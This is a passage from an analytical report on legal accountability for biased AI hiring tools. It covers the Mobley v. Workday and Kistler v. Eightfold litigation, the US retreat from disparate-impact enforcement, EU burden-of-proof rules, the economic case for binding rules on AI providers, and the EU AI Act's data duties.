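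That July, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that an outside firm can be liable if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries out that function. She compared a 1982 case in which an outside administrator's calculations led to lower pensions for women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

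Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it do not know this. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. In this case, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

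Lin limited the theory by distinguishing tools that take part in the decision from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". A company that supplies a general-purpose language model to a hiring-software firm is further from the decision, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. So if Mobley wins, the ruling might cover the firm that sells the screening tool but not the developer of the model inside it, even if the bias came from the developer's post-training.

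In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants nationwide aged 40 and over to join his age claim. She reasoned that they all shared the question of whether the system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the alleged breadth of the discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the lawsuit. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

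A higher court could later end the age claims on a point of law, without examining the software. Federal appeals courts for two other regions have ruled that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Lin disagreed in a March 2026 order, which Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* treats as unremarkable. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

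California's own discrimination law may give claimants a stronger basis for suing. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled that it can apply even to people who live and seek work in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge that allegation. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Claimants therefore don't have to prove first that Workday's customers broke the law.

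In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the tools penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

### What Mobley has not proved

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they are plausible. Lin relied partly on the speed of the rejections, one of which arrived less than an hour after Mobley applied at 12:55 a.m. That timing suggests an automated decision, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, could work just as fast.

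She also relied on the number of rejections, which is weaker evidence than it looks because some applicants will be rejected 100 times even without discrimination. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is an offer for about 7.6% of applications. If every application had that chance independently of the others, about 1 person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row (0.924^100). If each had a 2% chance, 13% of people would be.

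A better test would compare employers that switched the tools on with similar employers that left them off. Suppose employers without the tools interview 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones, while employers with the tools interview 10% of younger applicants and 5% of older ones. The wider gap would suggest that the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage.

The plaintiffs have not been able to make this comparison for age. In filings of November 10, 2026, summarised by Bot Mutiny, Workday says that the applicant data contain no ages, that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and that for the great majority of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The expert could estimate ages from graduation dates, but Workday's tools might use the same dates, and an audit can mislead if it uses the same proxy as the model it checks.

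Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a poor test because, if more than nine in ten applications fail anyway, most people will report rejections from both kinds of employer, even if the tools halve an older applicant's chances.

Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias tests. The company can therefore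 tell the public that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, while withholding the results from the people who say they were harmed.

For the same reason, Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests. A defender of the ruling could say that companies would test less if they had to give the results to their opponents. That may be true, but then the lawsuit cannot bring out the evidence that the argument from existing law depends on.

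Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But she ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. Those reports cover race and sex, so they can't supply the missing data on age.

In the study of pymetrics, the adverse impact on Black applicants was limited to some positions. If Workday's tools behave similarly, some applicants have a good claim and others have none, which would support Workday's argument that a court can judge its role only job by job. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, but Workday says it only provides a connection to other companies' AI.

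Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether the age claimants can continue as a group and whether the lawsuit can become a class action on race, sex, age and disability.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants have tried to avoid having to prove a disparity. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose software rates applicants for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a "consumer report", like a credit file or a background check, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that they allege Eightfold compiled personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent.

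The Act regulates both the employer and the company that makes the report. An employer who plans to reject an applicant because of a report must first warn the applicant, wait a reasonable time and then send a second notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. The reporting company must get the employer to certify that it will comply, and must let people see their files and dispute errors.

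Eightfold responds that it is not a reporting agency but a maker of software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests that much depends on how far a tool goes beyond organising facts. The argument for treating a tool as a reporting agency is weak if it just lists job titles and dates, but stronger if it infers "hireability" or compares a candidate with an employer's best staff.

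If the applicants win, vendors like Eightfold would have duties before any rejection, and claimants would not need statistics about anyone else. But the remedy would address secrecy and error, not bias. A vendor could let every applicant inspect an accurate file and a score, and still score women lower because the training labels came from prejudiced managers.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

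Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, so Mobley's federal case depends on disparate impact, which is why the current administration's policy matters.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC's guidance on AI and adverse impact, which the agency had cited in support of Mobley, was later deleted. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the four-fifths guidelines continued the policy.

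Trump's executive order cannot repeal a statute, and about three weeks after he signed it, Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while private claimants have to find lawyers willing to pay for years of disputes over data. In January, Lin (2026) questioned whether Mobley's lawyers intended to invest what the case required.

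The order's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to balance racial groups instead of judging people individually. That does happen, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. The city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored high enough, and said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The US Supreme Court ruled against the city. AI makes balancing easier, since a developer can adjust a model until it reaches an impact ratio of 0.8.

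Supporters reply that the law does not require equal results, because an employer can justify a gap, as with the warehouse's lifting test. Their reply is more convincing than the objection when a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the football team. The objection is stronger when proving that a test is valid costs more than adjusting its results, but it is then a better argument against using the ratio as a target than against asking employers to justify a gap.

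Men and white applicants would also lose protection if disparate-impact claims were no longer available. If a language model rejects a man because of subtle differences in wording between men's and women's CVs, rather than his stated sex, he may need to bring a disparate-impact claim, as Mobley does.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The claimant must still show that discrimination occurred. The federal government has also opposed state rules in court, joining xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*).

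### The burden of proof in Europe

Claimants initially have less to prove under the EU's equality directives. Once they establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate.

In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Danish company where men earned 6.85% more than women on average and employees could not tell how the company calculated individual pay. The court held that in such a case the employer has to prove that its pay system does not discriminate. An employer who can't explain the scores from a vendor's AI system could be in a similar position, which gives it a reason to demand an explanation before it buys the system.

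In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a judge may count a refusal to disclose any information against the employer when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

Even so, the claimant needs some evidence before the burden of proof shifts. The union that brought the *Danfoss* case had pay figures for many employees, whereas a rejected applicant usually knows only their own result. The shift also helps mainly against the employer, who may have no more access to the training data than the applicant does.

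### Lawsuits after the harm and duties before it

Lawsuits have advantages over detailed rules. Lawmakers do not need to predict which groups a model will disadvantage or what kind of software will do it, so a statute from 1964 can apply to a tool from 2024. A company pays damages only if someone proves a violation, so developers of harmless systems avoid the cost of compliance, though not the cost of defending themselves. The threat of liability can also influence companies that nobody sues.

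But that threat depends on the chance of detection. By the March 2027 hearing, Mobley's lawsuit will be four years old, and no court will yet have ruled on whether the software discriminates. Workday has since added tools to its product from HiredScore, which it acquired in 2024, so a judgment may concern software that employers no longer use. Money paid years later also does not give an applicant the lost job.

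The most serious gap is in the evidence. A duty to record which applicants a tool scored, and to test the results by group in a form that a regulator or court could see, would supply much of what Mobley lacks. It would make existing law easier to enforce and help innocent vendors clear their names. It would not need to settle which disparities are unlawful, since courts already decide that. Without those records, each of the 15,000 applicants would have to find the evidence alone if Lin breaks up the age collective.

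## The argument for binding rules, premise by premise

The mixed record of voluntary commitments and the slow pace of lawsuits do not by themselves show that lawmakers should put new duties on AI providers. A fuller argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The people an AI system harms are seldom the provider's customers, so the provider does not bear the cost.
2. Neither those people nor the deployers can see from outside that the outputs are skewed.
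3. A provider that spends more on data, or turns down sales, loses business to rivals that do not.
4. The provider controls the training data and serves many deployers, so one correction reaches all of them.
5. Choosing between conflicting fairness criteria is a decision for the public, not for a company.

Supporters conclude that the law should bind providers directly. In *Digital Fairness, AI Self-Regulation and the Limits of Voluntary Safety Framework*, a post for the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, Watchorn and Frederiksen call it a "longstanding axiom" that corporate self-regulation is ineffective when vast sums are at stake. Google took the opposite view in 2019, claiming that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use" (quoted in Hadfield and Clark, *Regulatory Markets*, 2026).

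Neither generalisation is conclusive. American nuclear operators also had vast sums at stake, and their industry body reduced the risk of accidents, though it had the backing of a public regulator. The strength of the argument depends largely on how well each premise fits a particular kind of AI system.

### 1. The people harmed are seldom the customers

Employers pay the vendor for screening software, but the applicants the software rejects do not. Suppose a flaw in the software keeps 1,000 women a year from getting jobs that would have paid each of them $2,000 more than the jobs they end up with. Their combined loss is $2 million a year. If the vendor could fix the flaw for $500,000, the fix would be worth four times its cost, but the vendor would receive none of the $2 million. Economists call the women's loss an externality because it falls on people outside the sale.

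The flaw may not hurt the employer's business either, if the men it hires are as good as the women it rejects.

However, bias can be expensive for the companies involved. *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023), written for the Council of Europe, cites a 2022 survey by the AI software company DataRobot in which more than 36% of companies reported challenges or direct business impact from bias in their algorithms, such as lost customers, lost revenue or legal fees. "Challenges" could include minor trouble, though, and the companies could report only the bias they knew about.

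Bartoletti and Xenidis also cite the Apple credit card, which came under intense scrutiny in 2019 because women were reportedly getting less credit than husbands with the same income and credit score. Those women were the card's customers and could compare their credit limits with their husbands', whereas a rejected job applicant is not the vendor's customer and usually has no such comparison.

The first premise is therefore weak for products that people choose for themselves. Someone whose dictation software keeps making errors because of their accent will notice and can switch to another product. The premise is much stronger in hiring, welfare and policing, where someone else chooses the system.

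### 2. Outsiders cannot see the skew

A rejected applicant sees one decision. An employer sees more, but often too little to tell a skewed model from bad luck.

Suppose screening software selects 50% of men and 40% of women for one kind of job. For an employer with 50 applicants of each sex, it would typically select 25 men and 20 women. The significance test for selection rates then gives a *z* of about 1.0, well below the 1.96 threshold, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the vendor combined the results of 20 such employers, with 1,000 applicants of each sex in total, the same gap would give a *z* of about 4.5, which chance would almost never produce.

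Buyers could demand an audit before they sign a contract, and a government or a large bank may have enough bargaining power to get one. But an auditor needs data and often the model itself. *Beyond Debiasing*, a report by Balayn and Gürses for the network European Digital Rights, points out that auditors can get that access only if the provider agrees. It gives the example of Facebook, which banned researchers who had collected data about the platform to study its advertising system.

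A provider that agrees to an audit can still influence the result by supplying test data that suit its model, or by choosing a fairness measure after learning which ones the model passes. Balayn and Gürses cite a study of résumé-screening companies that claimed to be unbiased. Some treated gender as binary and did not test for discrimination based on disability or social class.

Separate audits are also wasteful. If 100 employers each pay $50,000 to audit the same software, they spend $5 million, much of it on repeating one another's work. Rejected applicants may never see the results.

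The second premise overstates the problem for language models that anyone can use. Researchers have measured hiring bias in dozens of these models by sending them matched CVs, without the providers' help. They can't do this with software that only paying customers can use, and a test of the underlying model doesn't show how a finished product treats an employer's real applicants.

### 3. Competition punishes the careful provider

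Balayn and Gürses note that correcting bias can make a model less accurate, raise the cost of developing it and delay its release. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that companies have no incentive to give up profits for the public's benefit.

Suppose two vendors, A and B, sell hiring software and each earns $10 million a year. Correcting its model would cost either vendor $7 million a year. Each corrected model would make employers trust hiring software more, which would bring in $8 million of extra business. But employers cannot tell which vendor has corrected its model, so the vendors would share the extra business equally. The table shows what each would earn, in millions of dollars a year.

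| | B corrects its model | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A corrects its model | A earns 11, B earns 11 | A earns 7, B earns 14 |
| A does nothing | A earns 14, B earns 7 | A earns 10, B earns 10 |

If B corrects its model, A earns $11 million by doing the same and $14 million by doing nothing. If B does nothing, A earns $7 million by correcting its model and $10 million by doing nothing. A is $3 million better off doing nothing in both cases, and so is B. So both do nothing and earn $10 million each, although they would have earned $11 million each if both had corrected their models. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

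A fine can change the outcome if its amount times the chance of having to pay it is more than $3 million. If inspectors catch half of the vendors that do nothing, the fine must be more than $6 million. If they catch one in ten, it must be more than $30 million, and if nobody checks, the rule has no effect on the vendors' choice.

Opponents reply that fairness can be a selling point. In this example, they would be right if employers could tell the two products apart. All of the $8 million would then go to the vendor that had corrected its model. Whatever B did, A would earn $11 million (10 − 7 + 8) by correcting its model and $10 million by doing nothing, so both vendors would correct their models without any rule.

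Some evidence supports this view. Hartzog and colleagues mention a study in which a "small cadre" of companies with active responsible-AI policies had 50% more revenue growth than their peers. But the policies may not have caused the growth, since a company that is growing fast can more easily afford them.

Buyers do not always want the fairer product either. British police forces lobbied to keep a biased face recognition system because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Suppose employers cared so little about fairness that each corrected model brought in only $4 million of extra business. If both vendors corrected their models, each would earn 10 − 7 + 4 = $7 million, less than if neither did. A rule would then make both vendors poorer, and only the benefit to applicants could justify it.

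With the original numbers, both vendors should welcome a rule that binds them equally. According to the title of DataRobot's announcement, which Bartoletti and Xenidis cite, 81% of technology leaders in the company's survey wanted government regulation of AI bias. That fits the prisoner's dilemma, but respondents' agreement with a survey question commits them to nothing, and an established company might also favour rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet.

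The same pressure makes it harder for companies to turn down sales. Hartzog and colleagues note that some companies at first held back the most dangerous face recognition tools, but they doubt that every company in an unregulated industry will keep doing so when there is so much money to be made.

### 4. One correction can reach every deployer

The maker of the hospital software that underrated Black patients' needs could replace the cost label in the training data once, for all its customers. Each hospital could at best have adjusted the scores it received.

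This advantage depends on customers sharing a model. A provider that builds custom models, as pymetrics did, has to check each one, because debiasing may work for some and fail for others.

Opponents also argue that lawmakers should regulate uses of a technology rather than the technology itself, because the harm depends on what deployers do with it. Hartzog and colleagues disagree, arguing that no technology is neutral because its design makes some tasks easier than others. Face recognition, for example, makes people easier to watch, which gives power to whoever is watching.

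That is a good reason to hold providers responsible for design, but it doesn't mean they can foresee every harm. Hadfield and Clark write that the engineers behind a face recognition system or a language model cannot anticipate and test all its uses. Users may know too little about the design to see how the system could go wrong in their setting. Balayn and Gürses add that many harms come to light only after release. For example, some transgender Uber drivers could not log in because the face recognition software worked poorly for them, a problem that bias audits had missed.

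A correction made by the provider can also spread a mistake. If a provider overcorrects a hiring bias against women, every employer that uses the model gets a bias against men. A correction that suits one use may also be wrong for another, since a hiring model should ignore an applicant's sex but a model that screens for breast cancer should consider a patient's.

The fourth premise therefore supports duties over what providers control, such as training data, labels, tests and documentation, but not responsibility for every result. A 2024 Connecticut bill, Senate Bill 2, divided duties this way. Deployers of high-risk systems would have had to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had the same duty only for risks arising from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems. The bill passed the state senate but died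 under threat of a veto.

### 5. Who should choose between fairness criteria

When two groups reoffend at different rates, a court's risk tool generally cannot have both equal false positive rates and equally reliable warnings across them, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Balayn and Gürses object that relying on companies to remove bias lets companies rather than lawmakers decide what counts as discrimination.

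Hadfield and Clark call this a "democratic deficit" and contrast AI with steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for boilers. The public could leave the details to engineers because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. People do not agree in the same way about which gaps between groups are unfair.

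Even so, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also a private body, published a report in 2021 that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI systems and ways to treat it. Hadfield and Clark consider this an inappropriate way to regulate discrimination. They would leave that to regulators, judges and juries who answer to the public. ISO's technical committees consist mostly of engineers and other industry experts, and the public has to pay to read what they produce. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 of ISO's AI standards.

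But lawmakers disagree about fairness too. Balayn and Gürses cite several studies in which people from different backgrounds disagreed about which measures to prioritise, and they ask how a public authority could choose between them democratically. A statute could also write one contested view into law. If it required equal false positive rates, it would settle the COMPAS dispute in ProPublica's favour and might stay in force long after opinion had changed.

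But a legislature does not have to write a formula into law. Disparate-impact law lets an employer justify a gap and has a court decide whether the justification is adequate. Disagreement is also a reason for elected representatives to make the choice in public, because voters can replace them if they object to it, whereas they have no such power over a vendor's engineers.

The weakness of an open-ended law is that it doesn't specify what a provider should build. Hadfield and Clark call this missing detail a "technical deficit". ISO's main standard for managing AI doesn't supply it, because each business sets its own fairness objectives and documents how it pursues them. Lawmakers can therefore endorse fairness in principle while leaving each company to decide what it requires in practice.

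### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that the market leaves some harm uncorrected. The conclusion also requires that a rule would prevent more harm than it causes.

Some business leaders warn that rules drive investment away. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, threatened to redirect €1 billion of investment in industrial AI to the United States and China if the EU did not ease its rules, according to *Setting the standards for AI*, an International Bar Association article (Mulrenan, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, also called for lighter rules on industrial AI. Busch complained that the EU treats data from machines like personal data, and that other laws already cover industrial AI. His argument supports exempting factory equipment, but it has little bearing on software that screens job applicants.

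Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs the Bar Association's working group on AI, told Mulrenan that regulation can encourage investment because it defines who is liable and gives companies legal certainty. His argument is plausible if the rules are clear, but a vague duty could add to uncertainty.

Rules can also favour large companies. If compliance costs every vendor $500,000 a year, a vendor with $100 million in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $2 million spends 25%. Some small vendors might close. More employers would then share the same few vendors, which could increase the risk that the same people are rejected everywhere.

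Large companies also have more influence over what the rules require. They can pay employees to work full-time on technical standards, which few small businesses or charities can afford. Hadfield and Clark cite research on American accounting standards in which industry groups supplied 60% to 65% of the responses to draft rules. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen through lobbying, shared professional networks or the regulator's dependence on the industry for information. A binding rule shaped by the largest providers may achieve little more than self-regulation would, and make it harder for others to compete.

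Another objection is that rules quickly become outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before the law was finished. As Mulrenan notes, the new general-purpose systems did not fit neatly into the draft's risk categories, so lawmakers had to revise the draft.

Hartzog and colleagues reply that rules about a specific technology may become outdated, but broad standards last. The US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices is nearly a century old, and officials now use it against weak data security. This is a good answer to the concern about outdated rules, but it conflicts with Lund's argument about certainty. A broad standard lasts because it leaves details open, which also makes companies unsure of their duties.

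The harm from delaying an AI system depends on what the system would replace. Suppose 1,000 qualified women apply to an employer each year. Recruiters wrongly reject 300 of them, and a new model would wrongly reject only 200. A rule delays the model by a year for testing and improvements, which reduce the number to 150. The delay causes 100 extra rejections in the first year and then prevents 50 a year, so the improved model must be used for two years to make up for the harm. If the employer replaces it sooner, the rule has done more harm than good. But if the untested model would have rejected 400 women, the delay prevents harm from the first day.

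An automated system can treat disadvantaged groups better or worse than human decision-makers do. An early study found smaller racial disparities in automated loan underwriting than in manual underwriting, and many language models favour groups that human employers disfavour, but other systems have widened gaps between groups. A trial like Amsterdam's first one, in which the model's flags had no consequences for applicants, can show which effect a model has before anyone relies on it.

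Opponents of regulation also point to China. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, said in 2021 that China was not busy "stopping things because of regulation". Hadfield and Clark answer that China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, including a duty to take effective measures against discrimination when training models. They acknowledge that some observers think China's approach gives its public little real protection. These rules weaken the claim that China leaves its AI companies unregulated, but how much they slow those companies depends on enforcement.

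### Alternatives to detailed rules

Lawmakers could accept the argument without telling providers how to build their models. The main alternatives are also legal duties, so lawmakers would mostly be choosing who works out the details and who checks the results.

**Liability** makes providers pay for harm and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. Hartzog and colleagues want AI companies to be liable for foreseeable harm, as makers of other products are. They also point to a principle the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already uses, under which a company can be liable for giving others the means to treat people unfairly. That principle could apply to the developer of a language model used in a hiring tool, who might not count as an employer's agent under the theory in *Mobley v. Workday*.

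The principle still requires evidence of harm. When the FTC sued a company that sold people's location data, a federal court in 2023 found the agency's theory plausible but held that it had not alleged that consumers were suffering the harm or were likely to suffer it. In the two-vendor example, damages work like a fine, so they deter a vendor only if their expected cost exceeds $3 million. Because victims seldom have enough evidence to win, the damages in each successful case would have to be very large.

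**Mandatory disclosure** would help employers tell the corrected model from the uncorrected one, so that the extra business went to the vendor that had corrected its model. Bartoletti and Xenidis recommend that governments consider requiring organisations that use AI to publish statistics that others could use to assess its discriminatory effects. Hartzog and colleagues regard transparency alone as a "half measure", because people who can see a problem may have no power to fix it, and because it leaves individuals to find and interpret the information.

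Their criticism applies well to a notice telling applicants that an employer uses AI. It applies less to disclosing selection rates by group, because an employer who reads them can change vendors, and a regulator or a claimant's lawyer can use them as evidence. But disclosure does little if the buyer prefers the skewed product.

Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, who works for the AI provider Anthropic, propose **licensed private regulators**. The government would set an outcome, such as no unjustified disparate impact in hiring, and license several private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Since all the regulators would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences, they would compete on cost and efficiency.

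For face recognition, one regulator might check whether the training data were representative, another might run statistical tests on the outputs, and a third might ask panels of people, like juries, to judge sample cases. A government that doubted whether balanced training data guaranteed fair results could refuse to license the first regulator. In 2024, Schmidt, who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, supported a similar market in AI testing companies.

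The danger is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation authority relied heavily on the company to certify its own systems and lacked the money to supervise it properly.

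Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, and that competing regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. But officials would still need the money and expertise to check the regulators' results, and the will to revoke their licences. The regulators would also need enough companies to compete for. Many vendors sell hiring software, but few developers make the most powerful language models, so competition between regulators might not work where a single provider's mistake reaches the most people.

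Hartzog and colleagues propose **duties of loyalty and care**, alongside outright bans on practices such as predictive policing and fully automated hiring. A duty of loyalty forbids a company from exploiting people who trust it. Their preferred model is a 2023 bill in the US Congress that would have barred online platforms from designing technology or using personal data in ways that substantially conflict with a person's best interests. Courts and lawmakers would add more specific rules for particular settings, as they have for doctors and lawyers.

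A duty of loyalty makes sense when a job-seeker asks a chatbot to write a résumé. If the chatbot lists less experience for women than for men, as ChatGPT's résumés suggest it might, the provider has arguably failed someone who relied on it. The duty is harder to apply to screening software, because the applicants did not choose the vendor and are competing for the same job. If 100 people apply and the employer will hire only one, the vendor cannot act in the best interests of them all.

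A duty of care fits screening better, because it requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm whether or not the victim trusted the company. The Connecticut bill would also have presumed that a developer used reasonable care if it gave deployers documentation of its system's intended use, training data and tests, and published certain information about the system. That would have reassured small vendors, but it also risked the box-ticking that Hartzog and colleagues criticise elsewhere. The presumption was rebuttable, so a developer with perfect paperwork could still have lost, but only to someone with evidence that its model discriminated and that the developer should have known.

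## What rules for AI providers require and how they have fared

Governments have tried several kinds of binding rules. The European Union put duties about training data into law, Colorado adopted a duty of care and then repealed it, and New York City required audits. Only New York City's law has been in force long enough to produce results.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do about bias | Position in December 2026 |
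|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | Examine the data for bias and take appropriate measures | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Lawmakers repealed it before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Developers and deployers | Document the system, notify people and offer human review | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
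| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Publish an independent audit every year | In force since July 2023 |

### Duties on training data in the EU

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that learn from data, such as software for hiring or lending. The table follows Osborne Clarke's consolidated text and adds an example of a problem each clause could catch.

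| Clause | What the provider must address | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Design choices | Using nationality as a feature in a fraud model |
| 2(b) | Where the data came from and, for personal data, the original reason for collecting them | Welfare records from areas that inspectors visited more often |
| 2(c) | How staff label, clean and combine the data | Amsterdam's subjective labels for suspect applications |
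| 2(d) | What the data are supposed to measure | Medical costs as a stand-in for illness |
| 2(e) and 2(h) | Whether there are enough suitable data, and how to fill gaps | Five women among 100 borrowers with career breaks |
| 2(f) | Biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where outputs become new inputs | Prejudiced managers' hiring decisions, or crime records from past patrols |
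| 2(g) | Appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Removing an irrelevant proxy |
| 3 | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Too few women in a collection of X-rays |
| 4 | The places and settings where people will use the system | Face recognition trained in one country and sold in another |

The managers' hiring file from the worked example could meet clause 3, because it was relevant, complete and correct, but a model trained on it would still favour men. Clause 2(f) requires the provider to look for this bias, and clause 2(g) requires the provider to act on what it finds.

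Neither clause limits how large a gap may remain. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", and the provider is the first to judge. Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics", so a provider may not choose a fairness measure after seeing which ones the model passes, though it could still choose a lenient one in advance.

Article 10 is poorly suited to language models. Its duties apply to the high-risk system, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is responsible for training data it has probably never seen.

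In hiring, lending and most other sensitive uses, providers will check their own compliance. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards, and Article 74 of the Act gives them access to the training and test data. Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher limit applies to large companies and the lower to small ones, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. An order to withdraw the system from the market could cost it far more.

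Nobody yet knows how well the EU's duties for AI in hiring, lending and similar uses will work. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives providers more time to prepare, but until the duties apply, people assessed by these systems have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

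### Why testing for bias needs sensitive data

A provider cannot reliably measure how a model treats ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, because guessing it from proxies distorts the result.

EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a provider can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules but needs an exception to test for ethnic bias.

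The 2024 version of the AI Act made one for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only as far as is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if they meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
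- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised staff have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The company records why it needed the data.

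The privacy objection is that records of people's ethnicity or religion can leak or be used for the discrimination they were meant to expose. An agency that collected nationality for a fairness test would hold the same information that the Dutch tax authority used to help choose which families to check, and misuse would most harm the people the test is meant to protect.

Strict limits on access and reuse partly address this objection. A provider also needs the data for only a sample of people. With about 390 people from each of two groups, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%. It could record ethnicity only for volunteers, though they may differ from people who refuse.

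The conditions also make some tests harder. Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model looked fairer on one set of applications but was skewed on the next. A provider that had deleted its sensitive data after the first correction would have to collect more to discover a change like this. Read literally, the ban on sharing also stops employers from sending a vendor their applicants' ethnicity, which is a problem when each employer has too few applicants for a reliable test. If the groups are large enough to hide individuals, employers could instead send the number of applicants and selections in each group, which is all the significance test needs.

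Article 4a permits testing for bias but does not require it. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to test, but an employer that uses such a system may choose whether to test it for ethnic bias.

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

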